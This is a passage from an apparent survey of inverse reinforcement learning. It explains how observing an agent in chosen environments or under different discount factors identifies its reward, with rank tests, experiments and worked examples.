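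The limit on mistakes is much higher when the person provides only trajectories. The person watches the assistant act, objects to the first clearly bad action, and demonstrates from that state onwards, since a demonstration from the beginning might never reach it. One trajectory is a noisy sample of the person's policy, so the assistant averages a batch of them before each cut. The limit now grows with d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε roughly quadruples it, whereas in the earlier version it added only a fixed number of mistakes.

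### Choosing environments by the cost of being wrong

Volume weights all uncertainty equally, including uncertainty that would never affect a decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead choose environments by expected loss. For each environment in the collection, their Bayesian observer finds the policy with the smallest expected loss relative to the policy of someone who knows the reward. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that loss is largest. If R(y) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this rule also picks the three-step detour at the hub.

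When the largest expected loss falls to zero, the average of the rewards the observer still considers possible gives an optimal policy in every environment in the collection. The observer may then stop while still uncertain about rewards that don't affect any decision in those environments. That is sensible for an engineer who will use the robot in those environments, but the observer has not fully identified the reward.

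They tested the rule in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and several strips of lava worth −1. The observer can add or move obstacles, and sees two trajectories in each maze it builds. In an unchanged maze the agent always walks to the nearest goal, so watching it there would never reveal the other two. Using the rule, the observer builds mazes that lead the agent to goals it has not yet found, and after three mazes it had located all three goals and the lava strips. Random obstacles did not achieve this, and in a second maze, eight random layouts were still not enough to find all three goals.

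A harder test used a continuous maze and three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a swimming chain of links. The observer had only simulators of the environments, not their transition probabilities. It could see the expert in up to 20 variants of each task, with extra walls, different gravity or altered bodies. The experimenters scored it on ten variants it had never seen. Each method had 50 trajectories, which the methods with several environments spread over five variants, or ten in the maze. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behaviour.

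| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Imitation in several environments | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| Imitation in one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning a reward in several environments beat learning it in one on every task. The evidence for choosing the environments rather than picking them at random is weaker. Random choice scored slightly higher with the hopper and HalfCheetah, and with five to ten runs per task, none of the gaps between chosen and random environments is as large as twice its standard error. In the swimming task, simply copying the expert beat every other method and the expert itself. Copying works there because the changes to gravity and to the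 swimmer's body hardly affected what the swimmer should do.

More data from one environment did not make up for the lack of variety. In the continuous maze, the reward learned in the original layout did not improve significantly with more trajectories, while 25 trajectories from chosen layouts brought performance to about 65% of the expert's. Choosing environments takes more computation, because the number of policies the program has to optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds. Choosing five environments for one robot took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

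### Choosing where the agent starts

Other researchers choose whatever should tell them most about the reward, regardless of how harmful a mistake would be. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues) generates environments with an information-theoretic algorithm. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses *expected information gain*, the amount by which a demonstration should reduce the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the reward. To estimate it, the observer samples rewards from its current beliefs and simulates demonstrations from a softmax agent with each reward. It then calculates how much more likely each demonstration is under the reward that produced it than under the sampled rewards on average.

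Their formulas allow the observer to choose the transition probabilities, but in their experiments the observer chooses only the square on which a demonstration begins. Varying the starting state can at best reveal the agent's whole policy in one environment, and that leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as observing the policy directly. A new environment can show how the agent acts in the same state when its actions have different consequences, which no choice of starting state can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same distinction.

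One of the two test environments in Bajgar and colleagues' experiments avoids this limit because the observer has only three numbers to find. It is a 6 by 6 grid with a goal worth 100, path squares worth −1, and water, mud and lava squares. The observer knows the type of every square but not the penalties for water, mud and lava, each of which can be up to 100. The other environment is a 7 by 7 grid with a different random reward on every square. In both, choosing starting squares by expected information gain left the observer less uncertain than choosing them at random, and led to a better policy.

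The smaller grid also has a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. All actions have the same result there, so a softmax agent chooses each with equal probability. Kweon and colleagues (2023) had proposed requesting demonstrations where the agent's actions are hardest to predict. In this grid, their rule selects the jail every time, and the demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward. Selecting by expected information gain avoids the jail because every candidate reward predicts the same random behaviour there, so a demonstration would be no evidence for one reward over another.

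Bajgar and colleagues also compared whole trajectories with single actions. One trajectory gave the observer more information than one action, but less than well-chosen single actions equal in number to the trajectory's steps. Which is better depends on whether an expert finds it easier to drive for a minute or to answer questions about unrelated moments. Simulating demonstrations also takes time. Concentrating on the most promising starting squares gave the same results with about half as many simulations.

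A follow-up, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the best questions depend on whether the observer wants to learn the reward or find a good policy. Once the observer knows that one action is better than another, learning the size of the difference improves its estimate of the reward but not its policy. The paper therefore adds a second criterion, which measures information about whether the observer's own policy is nearly optimal in each state. In a 10 by 10 grid with only two possible starting squares, a version of this criterion that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss within 50 questions. The unweighted version and the criterion that targets the reward both did worse. In an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the policy and reward criteria did about equally well, both at learning the reward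 and at finding a good policy.

The paper proves an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed to be 1 − δ confident that a policy's loss is below ε. The limit is useful mainly as a proof that the process ends. It is about nine trillion demonstrations for 100 states, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a softmax agent with λ = 0.25 and ε = δ = 0.1.

### Choosing transition probabilities by information gain

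Villin and colleagues use an information criterion to choose the environment. They assume a softmax agent with a known λ, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the agent's policy would respond to small changes in these weights. The response is zero for changes that the environment cannot reveal, such as potential shaping. They add up the information from all the demonstrations so far, then pick the environment where the policy would respond most to the weight changes they have the least information about.

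In the hub, if R(x) = 1, R(y) = 0.5 and λ = 1, a softmax agent picks x about 92% of the time. Adding a three-step detour to x makes the agent almost equally likely to pick x or y, and one choice then gives about 3.6 times as much information about R(y) as it would without the detour. Like bisection, such a rule favours environments where the agent is close to indifferent between options that the observer wants to compare.

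At first the observer knows too little about the reward to calculate these responses reliably, so the method begins with a warm-up that goes through the environments in turn. After the warm-up, the bound on the agent's loss in the worst environment depends only on the number of independent reward weights that can be learned from the collection, and no longer on the collection's size. If one environment in a hundred is informative, an observer who keeps going through them in turn uses 99% of the demonstrations on uninformative environments.

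The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions, in sets of ten. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. The next table gives results for sets whose members differed from one another evenly, and for sets in which some were much more unusual than others. It shows the worst loss in 1,000 new environments after 100 trajectories, multiplied by 100.

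| Choice of environments | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments differ from one another to a similar degree, most of the benefit comes from using more than one, and taking turns among them works nearly as well as any clever rule. Choice matters more when the environments are unequal. With 100 random mazes, the information rule needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. In both experiments the rule worked best without the warm-up, although the proof requires it. In the mazes, the two-phase method caught up after about 60 trajectories.

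The information rule often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues had found that their observer learned nothing from unsolvable random mazes. The results differ partly because of how much room the agent has. An agent shut in a corner shows almost nothing about the rest of the maze. But a softmax agent that can roam widely without reaching a goal moves at random, which shows that all the squares within its reach are worth the same. An optimal agent would not provide this evidence, because it may take any action when it is indifferent.

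Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to environments outside the collection by adding a term for reward differences that matter in the new environment but that no environment in the collection reveals. More demonstrations in the old environments do not reduce this term. To reduce it, the observer has to add an environment that reveals those differences.

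## When are two environments enough for a softmax agent?

A softmax agent reveals much more about its reward than an optimal agent, for which each extra digit of precision requires another experiment. The softmax agent's policy in a single environment determines the whole reward r(s, a) except for d numbers, one for each of the d states, and a second environment usually determines those. The experimenter does not have to design the second environment, because almost any change works in principle, although some changes are so uninformative that no realistic amount of data would be enough.

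### Two formulas for one reward

Suppose the same softmax agent acts in two environments with the same states, actions and reward. The first has transition probabilities P₁ and discount factor γ₁, and the agent's policy there is π₁. The second has P₂, γ₂ and π₂. Let v be the agent's value function in the first environment and w its value function in the second. The one-environment theorem then gives two formulas for the same reward:

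r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a | s) + v(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a | s) + w(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w(s′)

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

[v(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] − [w(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w(s′)] = λ log [π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)].

The observer knows everything here except v and w. With k actions there are dk linear equations in 2d unknowns, and once the observer has solved them for v, the first formula gives the reward.

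The second environment changes what each action leads to, or how much the agent values future rewards, but keeps the immediate reward the same. The change in the agent's choices therefore shows how much of its preference came from future rewards.

An added constant always remains unknown, and whether anything else does depends on the two environments. Any two rewards that explain the first policy differ by a shaping term, v(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for some v, and if both also explain the second policy, the same difference must be a shaping term there too. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if

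v(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = w(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w(s′) for all s and a

only when v or w is constant. They prove that for such a pair, either no reward explains both policies or the two policies identify the reward up to a constant. Unlike Amin and Singh's experiments, this also recovers the scale, because the observer is assumed to know λ.

Observing two policies lets us test the softmax model, because there may be no reward that fits both. With ten states and five actions there are 50 equations, at most 19 of which can be independent, so most pairs of policies have no reward in common. We can't test the model with a single policy if the reward r(s, a) is unrestricted, because some reward always fits it.

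### The rank test

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a way to calculate whether two environments are value-distinguishing, which is hard to tell by looking at them. For each action a, the calculation places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for a in the two environments. It then stacks these blocks for all the actions. With d states, the resulting matrix has 2d columns, and the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2d − 1.

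The matrix sends (v, −w) to zero exactly when v and w satisfy the equation in Cao and colleagues' definition. The constants v = 1/(1 − γ₁) and w = 1/(1 − γ₂) always satisfy it, so the rank is at most 2d − 1. If the rank equals 2d − 1, the only solutions are multiples of this pair. If v is constant, its shaping term is also constant, and only a constant w can match it because I − γ₂P₂ₐ is invertible. The two conditions are therefore equivalent. Each reduction of the rank by one below 2d − 1 adds one dimension in which the reward can vary without affecting either policy.

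The test uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an experimenter can run it before observing the agent. It also extends to more environments. With three environments, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank 3d − 1.

### The two-state example at γ = 0

In the two-state example, the agent chose evenly between staying and switching at γ = 0.9, which fitted both a constant reward and a lopsided one. Under the lopsided reward, switching gives 0.9 less reward than staying when the agent is in state 1, and 0.9 more when it is in state 2. Suppose the observer also sees the agent act with a discount factor of zero. The agent then chooses as it would on a known last step. Under the constant reward it still chooses evenly, but under the lopsided one it stays with probability 0.711 in state 1 and 0.289 in state 2.

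The stacked matrix has one row for each state and action:

| State and action | v(1) | v(2) | w(1) | w(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, switch | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0), and subtracting the third from the fourth gives the same numbers with opposite signs. One row is therefore redundant, and the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1.

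In state 1, the equations require 0.9(v(2) − v(1)) to equal the rise in the log-odds of staying when γ drops from 0.9 to 0. Under the lopsided reward, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.9, so state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1. In state 2, 0.9(v(2) − v(1)) must equal the *fall* in the log-odds of staying. This second equation is the redundant row, which the observer can use as a check. If the agent became more inclined to stay in both states when γ dropped, no single reward could explain its behaviour.

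### When only the discount factor changes

If the transition probabilities P are the same in both observations, the condition becomes simpler. Rearranging the equation in the definition gives

v(s) − w(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [γ₁v(s′) − γ₂w(s′)] for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected next value of u = γ₁v − γ₂w cannot depend on it either. If constants are the only functions with this property, then u is some constant c. Since v − w also equals c, solving the two equations shows that v and w are both constant. In matrix terms, the condition is that the matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences has rank d − 1.

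As Rolland and colleagues point out, this is the same condition under which a single policy identifies a reward that depends only on the state. Policies observed under two discount factors therefore identify a reward that also depends on actions in the same environments where one policy identifies a state-only reward. The example of the worker whose mornings always lead to evenings doesn't meet the condition, because the worker can't control the time of day under any discount factor.

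The condition can also fail less obviously. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the rank is 4 instead of 5, whichever two discount factors the observer uses. Under either action, the chance of moving to state 3 is 0.3 from state 1, 0.2 from state 2 and 0.5 from state 3. The actions differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between states 1 and 2. Adding −0.3, −0.2 and 0.61 to the rewards of states 1, 2 and 3 then leaves the agent's policy unchanged at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0. A third discount factor resolves the ambiguity, since the matrix for three observations has the required rank of 8.

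Cao and colleagues show that any two discount factors are enough when the state and the action are real numbers, the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. They assume that the action has some effect on the next state.

### Random problems and a noisy grid

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on the random environment with ten states and five actions where their search had failed to recover the reward from one policy. They gave the search a second policy, from an agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. From the same six starting points, the search then came close to the true reward every time, apart from a constant. The errors were about a tenth of their previous size, and Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the optimisation algorithm.

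They did not check whether their two environments were value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues checked this for 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always the required 2 × 18 − 1 = 35. This is weak evidence about real environments, because randomly drawn transition probabilities almost never line up in the way that would lower the rank, whereas the structure of real environments can make them do so.

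Their grid of 100 squares is a better test. The agent can move in four directions, and its reward depends on both the square and the direction, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. With some probability, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. Observing the agent with this probability at 0.4 and then at 0.2 was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Changing only the agent's discount factor was also enough. Rolland and colleagues solved the linear equations directly by least squares, so they didn't need a search.

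### Environments that are nearly alike

In all these experiments, the algorithm received the agent's exact policies. When the policies are estimated, Hadamard's third condition, stability, matters, and the rank does not measure it. In the two-state example, the rank is 3 for any second discount factor other than 0.9, even 0.8999.

Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero here because of the constants. If the second-smallest is tiny compared with the largest, some non-constant change in the value functions barely affects the data, so the observer will estimate it badly.

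In the two-state example, once the observer knows that the agent chooses evenly at γ = 0.9, the log-odds of staying in state 1 at a second discount factor γ₂ are (0.9 − γ₂) times the difference in value between the states. That difference is 1 for the lopsided reward and 0 for the constant one. The last column of the table shows how many choices in state 1 the observer needs at γ₂ to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1.

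| Second discount factor | Chance of staying in state 1, lopsided reward | Largest singular value ÷ second-smallest | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.1% | 2.8 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 34 | 40,000 |
| 0.89 | 50.2% | 360 | 4,000,000 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which the observer gets the reward backwards. An agent receives 1 for each step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad three times in four whatever the agent does. In the second, it is bad one time in four, except that one of the two actions in the bad state raises this chance by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for every β above zero. But with β = 0.01, the agent takes the action that raises the chance 49.8% of the time, and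 an agent who preferred the bad state would take it 50.2% of the time. An observer with ordinary data could easily settle on the reversed reward, since the agent's behaviour is almost optimal for it in both environments.

The mistake shows only when the agent gains some control. In a third environment, one action keeps the agent in the good state and the other sends it to the bad state for a step. The agent leaves the good state 34% of the time under the true reward, but would leave it 64% of the time under the reversed reward.

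Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a d-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces always share the constants. The *second principal angle* between them, θ, measures how close they are to sharing another direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If the agent's behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal for the estimated reward, then acting on that reward in any environment falls short of optimal under the true reward by at most a constant times ε̂/sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

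The constant is very large. For two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the product of just two of its factors is about two trillion. This is a worst-case bound, so it is a poor guide to typical problems, but it grows as λ shrinks because log-odds are hard to estimate when the agent is nearly certain to choose one action.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour simulated agents in a grid with a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other, and varied the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. The stronger the wind, the more the two environments differed, and the closer the estimated reward came to the true one.

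### Errors in the transition probabilities

The observer may also have to estimate the environments' transition probabilities, which can make the rank test misleading. Suppose the two environments are identical, so the second adds no information. Sampling errors will still make the two estimates slightly different, so the estimated matrix will usually pass the test.

Rolland and colleagues give a safer version. Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, and suppose the error in each transition matrix is at most ε, measured by how much it can stretch a vector. The true matrix is certain to have the required rank if

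σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the two-state example, this allows an error of about 0.45 when the second discount factor is 0, but only 0.004 when it is 0.89. By their bound on sampling error, an observer needs about 80 sampled transitions per action in the first case and about half a million in the second to be 95% sure of meeting the threshold. Meeting the threshold establishes only that the reward is identifiable, not that the observer's estimate of it is accurate.

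### How fast the error falls

Until recently, inverse reinforcement learning was only guaranteed to improve slowly with more data. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of demonstrations needed from each environment grows with 1/ε̂², where ε̂ is how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal for the estimated reward. Halving ε̂ therefore takes four times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a faster rate for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, and so does the mismatch between the agent's trajectories and those that the estimated reward predicts, so doubling the data halves both. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can beat this rate for the weights.

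The theorem's error measure, however, gives more weight to changes in the reward that affect behaviour strongly. If the two environments are nearly alike, the error can therefore be small by this measure but large in the reward itself. The paper also has to assume that behaviour responds at least a little to every change in the weights, which amounts to assuming that the reward is identifiable. If some changes have no effect on behaviour, the fast rate applies only to the others.

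Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee that extends this fast rate to several chosen environments. Their warm-up must first collect an amount of information that grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a trajectory.

Reward estimates can also converge in a single environment, even though the reward is not identifiable there. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves finite-sample guarantees for the reward that a least-squares rule selects from the feasible set, and van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for rewards that satisfy a chosen normalisation. More data brings these estimates closer to the selected reward, which may not be the agent's own.

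### One person under two discount factors

An experimenter can change the discount factor in a simulation but cannot set a person's patience, so the second observation of a person has to come from a different kind of change.

One possibility is to lower the person's effective discount factor by ending the session early. If the session stops after each step with probability q, whatever the person does, a later reward counts only if the session lasts that long, so someone with discount factor γ should act as if it were γ(1 − q). Announcing that the next choice is the last one lowers the effective discount factor to zero. This works only if the person believes the announcement and nothing they do in the session matters to them after it ends.

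Ending sessions at random controls the ratio of the two discount factors but not their level. Suppose the person has the lopsided reward and a discount factor of 0.9, and the experimenter ends the session with probability one half after each step, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.45. In state 1, the person now chooses to stay about 61% of the time. An observer who wrongly believes the two discount factors are 0.8 and 0.4 can still fit both policies perfectly. This observer correctly infers that the reward in state 1 is 0.9 lower for switching than for staying, but concludes that the reward for staying is 0.225 higher in state 2 than in state 1, when the true difference is 0.1. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices takes further assumptions or other data.

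An observer could also watch two people, one more patient than the other, and assume that they want the same things. If the first person is indifferent to everything and the second, who cares only about the present, prefers to stay in state 1 and leave state 2, their choices can match the two-state example exactly. The observer then wrongly attributes the lopsided reward to both. The consistency check does not detect this mistake, although with more states and actions it would detect many others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. It shows that simple extensions of the linear-programming approach can assign all of them the same discount factor, which removes the difference in patience that the method depends on.

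A change in the transition probabilities is often easier to find. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through an environment that changes over time, as financial markets do. For example, a commuter whose usual bridge closes for a year provides a second policy with the same patience and, hopefully, the same preferences. But the observer should discard the first weeks, when the commuter is still learning the new routes. If the closure also makes the remaining roads more crowded, it may change the reward for driving on them.

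## What can no set of environments reveal?

Observing a softmax agent in two well-chosen environments identifies its reward r(s, a) up to a constant. But if the reward also depends on the next state, even observing the agent in every possible environment may not be enough to identify it this precisely.

### Disliking the switch or disliking the move

In the two-state example, a softmax agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chose evenly under both the constant reward and the lopsided one, which gives 0.9 less for switching than for staying in state 1. If the experimenter disconnects the switch, both actions leave the agent where it is. Its future is then the same either way, so only the immediate reward affects its choice. Under the constant reward it still chooses evenly, but under the lopsided one it picks "stay" 71% of the time in state 1.

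The lopsided reward is a shaping term. For a reward r(s, a), shaping adds γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which contains an average over next states, and here that average uses the old transition probabilities. When the switch stops working, the agent still loses 0.9 for pressing it in state 1, but no longer gets the better future that made up for the loss.

Suppose instead that the reward depends on the move. The agent loses 0.9 whenever it goes from state 1 to state 2, gains 1 whenever it returns, and gets 0.1 for each step it remains in state 2. While the switch works, this agent behaves exactly like the others. When the switch is disconnected, the agent never moves, so it never loses the 0.9 and still chooses evenly. Its reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = −1. Neither this formula nor the proof that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged depends on the transition probabilities,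 so no environment with a discount factor of 0.9 can distinguish this reward from zero.

While the switch works, each action leads to a known next state, so the two versions coincide. Skalse and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a reward r(s, a) can absorb every shaping term in any deterministic environment. A reward that depends only on the state can do this in every environment only if Φ is constant.

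### What remains after every environment

A short derivation shows that shaping is the only thing that stays hidden for a softmax agent with a known λ. Suppose two rewards R(s, a, s′) both fit the agent's policy in every environment with discount factor γ, and let D(s, a, s′) be their difference. Cao and colleagues' theorem for a single environment implies that the average of D over next states equals v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for some function v, which could differ between environments.

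In an environment where no action moves the agent, this gives D(s, a, s) = (1 − γ)v(s), which determines v. Next, let one action in state s lead to another state s′, where the agent then remains for good, while a second action keeps it in s. The second action gives the same v(s) as before, and the first gives

D(s, a, s′) = v(s) − γv(s′).

The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and next state, so D is a shaping term with Φ = −v. If the rewards depend only on the state and action, D cannot vary with s′, so v must be constant. v must also be constant if the rewards depend only on the next state, because D then cannot vary with s.

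A second discount factor removes the shaping term. Suppose the two rewards also fit in every environment with discount factor γ₂, where γ₂ differs from γ₁. Their difference is then a shaping term under both:

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) = γ₂Φ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s) for all s and s′.

Rearranging gives γ₁Φ₁(s′) − γ₂Φ₂(s′) = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s). The left-hand side depends only on s′ and the right-hand side only on s, so both equal some constant c. Substituting Φ₂ = Φ₁ − c into the left-hand side gives

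Φ₁ = c(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂),

which is the same in every state. The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant.

This last step assumes that every transition is possible in at least one of the environments. If a transition never happens, its reward is never received, and the equation need not hold for that pair of states. For the worker who alternates between mornings and evenings, only two of the four equations apply, and they have solutions in which Φ₁ is not constant.

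The table gives what remains hidden when the softmax agent's λ is known and the experimenter can use any transition probabilities.

| Reward | After every environment with one discount factor | After adding a second discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| R(s) | A constant | A constant |
| R(s, a) | A constant | A constant |
| R(s, a, s′) | Any shaping term | A constant |

Redefining the state doesn't avoid the problem in the last row, because it rules out some of the experiments needed to identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues note that extra states can turn any reward R(s, a, s′) into one with a simpler form. For example, the mouse's larder could become two states, "just arrived" and "already there". But Amin and Singh's method would then require an action that takes a mouse from "already there" to "just arrived" without its leaving the larder, which is impossible.

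### The constant and the scale

The constant would affect behaviour only if the agent could stop collecting it, for example by quitting an activity. The observer would then need a known reference value to measure it, such as zero for quitting.

An optimal agent's behavior also doesn't reveal the scale of its reward. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an entropy bonus, which would provide a unit for measuring the reward. If λ is 1, doubling the rewards in the mouse's box raises a softmax mouse's chance of making the better choice from 68% to 82%. A known task reward also provides a unit. Both methods require knowing how much something else, either entropy or the task, is worth to the agent.

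With an optimal agent, the missing scale can also hide what kind of reward the agent has. Compare the original mouse, which gets 1 for each step it ends in the larder, with a mouse that gets 1 for entering the larder, loses 1 for leaving it and gets nothing otherwise. If R is the first mouse's reward, the second mouse's is R(s′) − R(s), and

R(s′) − R(s) = (1 − γ)R(s′) + [γR(s′) − R(s)].

The expression in brackets is a shaping term and 1 − γ is a positive factor, so two optimal mice with these rewards act alike in every environment and at every discount factor. The derivation above does not apply to them because it assumed that the rewards differ only by shaping, and these also differ in scale, by a factor that depends on γ. Softmax mice with λ = 1 would behave differently: in the original box, the one that likes being in the larder makes the better choice 68% of the time, and the one that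 likes entering it does so 59% of the time.

When the agent is optimal, some rewards r(s, a) also can't be identified from its behavior in any set of environments. A mouse that gets 1 for staying still in any room, and less than 1 for pushing, never pushes in any environment, because nothing it could reach would be better than staying still. No environment can show whether it gets 0 or −100 for pushing, or whether that reward varies by room. Amin and Singh exclude such cases by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

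### Things the agent cannot influence

So far the experimenter could choose any transition probabilities. Outside a laboratory, some parts of an agent's state, such as the weather, the time of day or the price of oil, change in the same way whatever the agent does. These are *exogenous variables*, which Rolland and colleagues define as variables whose next value depends only on their present value. They prove that if the state includes one, a reward r(s, a) cannot be identified from any number of environments.

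To see why, let e be the exogenous variable, and let M(e′ | e) be the probability that its next value is e′. Give the agent an extra reward c(e) on every step, which depends on e and nothing else. The expected discounted total of these extras is

W(e) = c(e) + γ Σ M(e′ | e) W(e′).

No action appears in this equation. The extras therefore raise the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, W(e), and the agent's policy does not change. Another environment may have a different discount factor or different probabilities M, which will change W. But W still won't depend on the agent's actions, so observing the policy there won't reveal the extras c(e) either.

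Rolland and colleagues prove the result with their rank test. For each value of the exogenous variable, the reward can change in one independent way that no policy reveals. If the variable has m values, the matrix for two environments with d states therefore has rank at most 2d − m, but identification requires a rank of 2d − 1.

For example, suppose a commuter cycles on dry days and takes the bus when it rains. Their choices show how much worse cycling is than the bus in the rain, but not whether they dislike rainy days regardless of how they travel. Following them through climates with more or less rain doesn't help, because they can't affect the weather in any of them. The worker's mornings and evenings are another example, since the time of day is also exogenous.

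The same problem affects rewards built from features. Larian and colleagues show that what one can learn about the weights depends on how the features differ across the agent's possible trajectories. Every policy gives the commuter the same expected number of rainy days, so the weight on rain can't be learned.

This result is consistent with Amin and Singh's theorem, because their experimenter could build an environment in which an action changes the weather. A job offer in a drier city would give the commuter roughly the same choice, as long as they didn't care about the job or the city for other reasons. So the ambiguity is experimental in Amin and Singh's sense, even though the experiments that would remove it may never be available.

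Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid in which the state consists of the agent's square and the direction of the wind, which pushes the agent one square. The wind direction is redrawn at each step, independently of the agent's actions. Observing the agent in more environments, each with a different wind distribution, reduced the number of undetermined dimensions of the reward, but only up to four environments. Adding more made no difference, and the reward was never fully identified. They conjecture that this limit is linked to the number of possible wind directions.

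### A firm that invests

Their most realistic example is a model of corporate investment by the economists Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited. A firm has capital k and productivity z, and chooses an investment rate a each period. Its next capital is (1 − δ)k + ak, where δ is the depreciation rate. Productivity follows its own random path, so it is exogenous. Rolland and colleagues allow 20 values each for capital and productivity, which gives 400 states, and 20 values for the investment rate. They observe the firm in two environments, where productivity shocks have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04.

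Identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 2 × 400 − 1 = 799, but the rank is 552, which leaves 247 dimensions of the reward undetermined besides the constant. The exogenous variable explains only 19 of them, since a variable with 20 values still allows a rank of 780. Much of the remaining ambiguity arises because the two environments are so similar. Investment has the same effect on capital in both, so any shaping term whose potential depends only on capital fits both policies.

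They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1. The test now uses a larger matrix with a column for each weight. The matrix has rank 803, the highest possible for 400 states and three features. Rolland and colleagues recover the weights exactly, including the scale, since they know λ. The constant is also determined, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state and for every action.

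The three features help because they rule out a separate bonus at each level of productivity. If an owner enjoyed boom years for their own sake, the model would be wrong, and no investment data could reveal the mistake.

Even with this assumption, the result is more fragile than the rank suggests. Shaping with a potential equal to the firm's capital adds γ[(1 − δ)k + ak] − k to the reward, and this term is itself a weighted sum of depreciated capital and investment. With γ = 0.9 and 10% depreciation, a firm that values its depreciated capital at 1 per unit and pays 1 per unit of investment behaves exactly like one that values it at 0.79 and pays 0.1. Changing the volatility of productivity cannot separate these two firms, so the rank could be at most 802 if capital followed the model's equation exactly. The full rank presumably comes from rounding capital to 20 values, which is a poor basis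 for telling an investment cost of 1 from a cost of 0.1. A second discount factor or the price of new equipment would separate the two firms properly.

### Is what remains superficial?

Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability "in some ways superficial", because it concerns only different ways of writing the same incentives. Amin and colleagues go further and call the remaining ambiguity "merely representational and of no real consequence", since an observer who has resolved everything else can act correctly in any new task.

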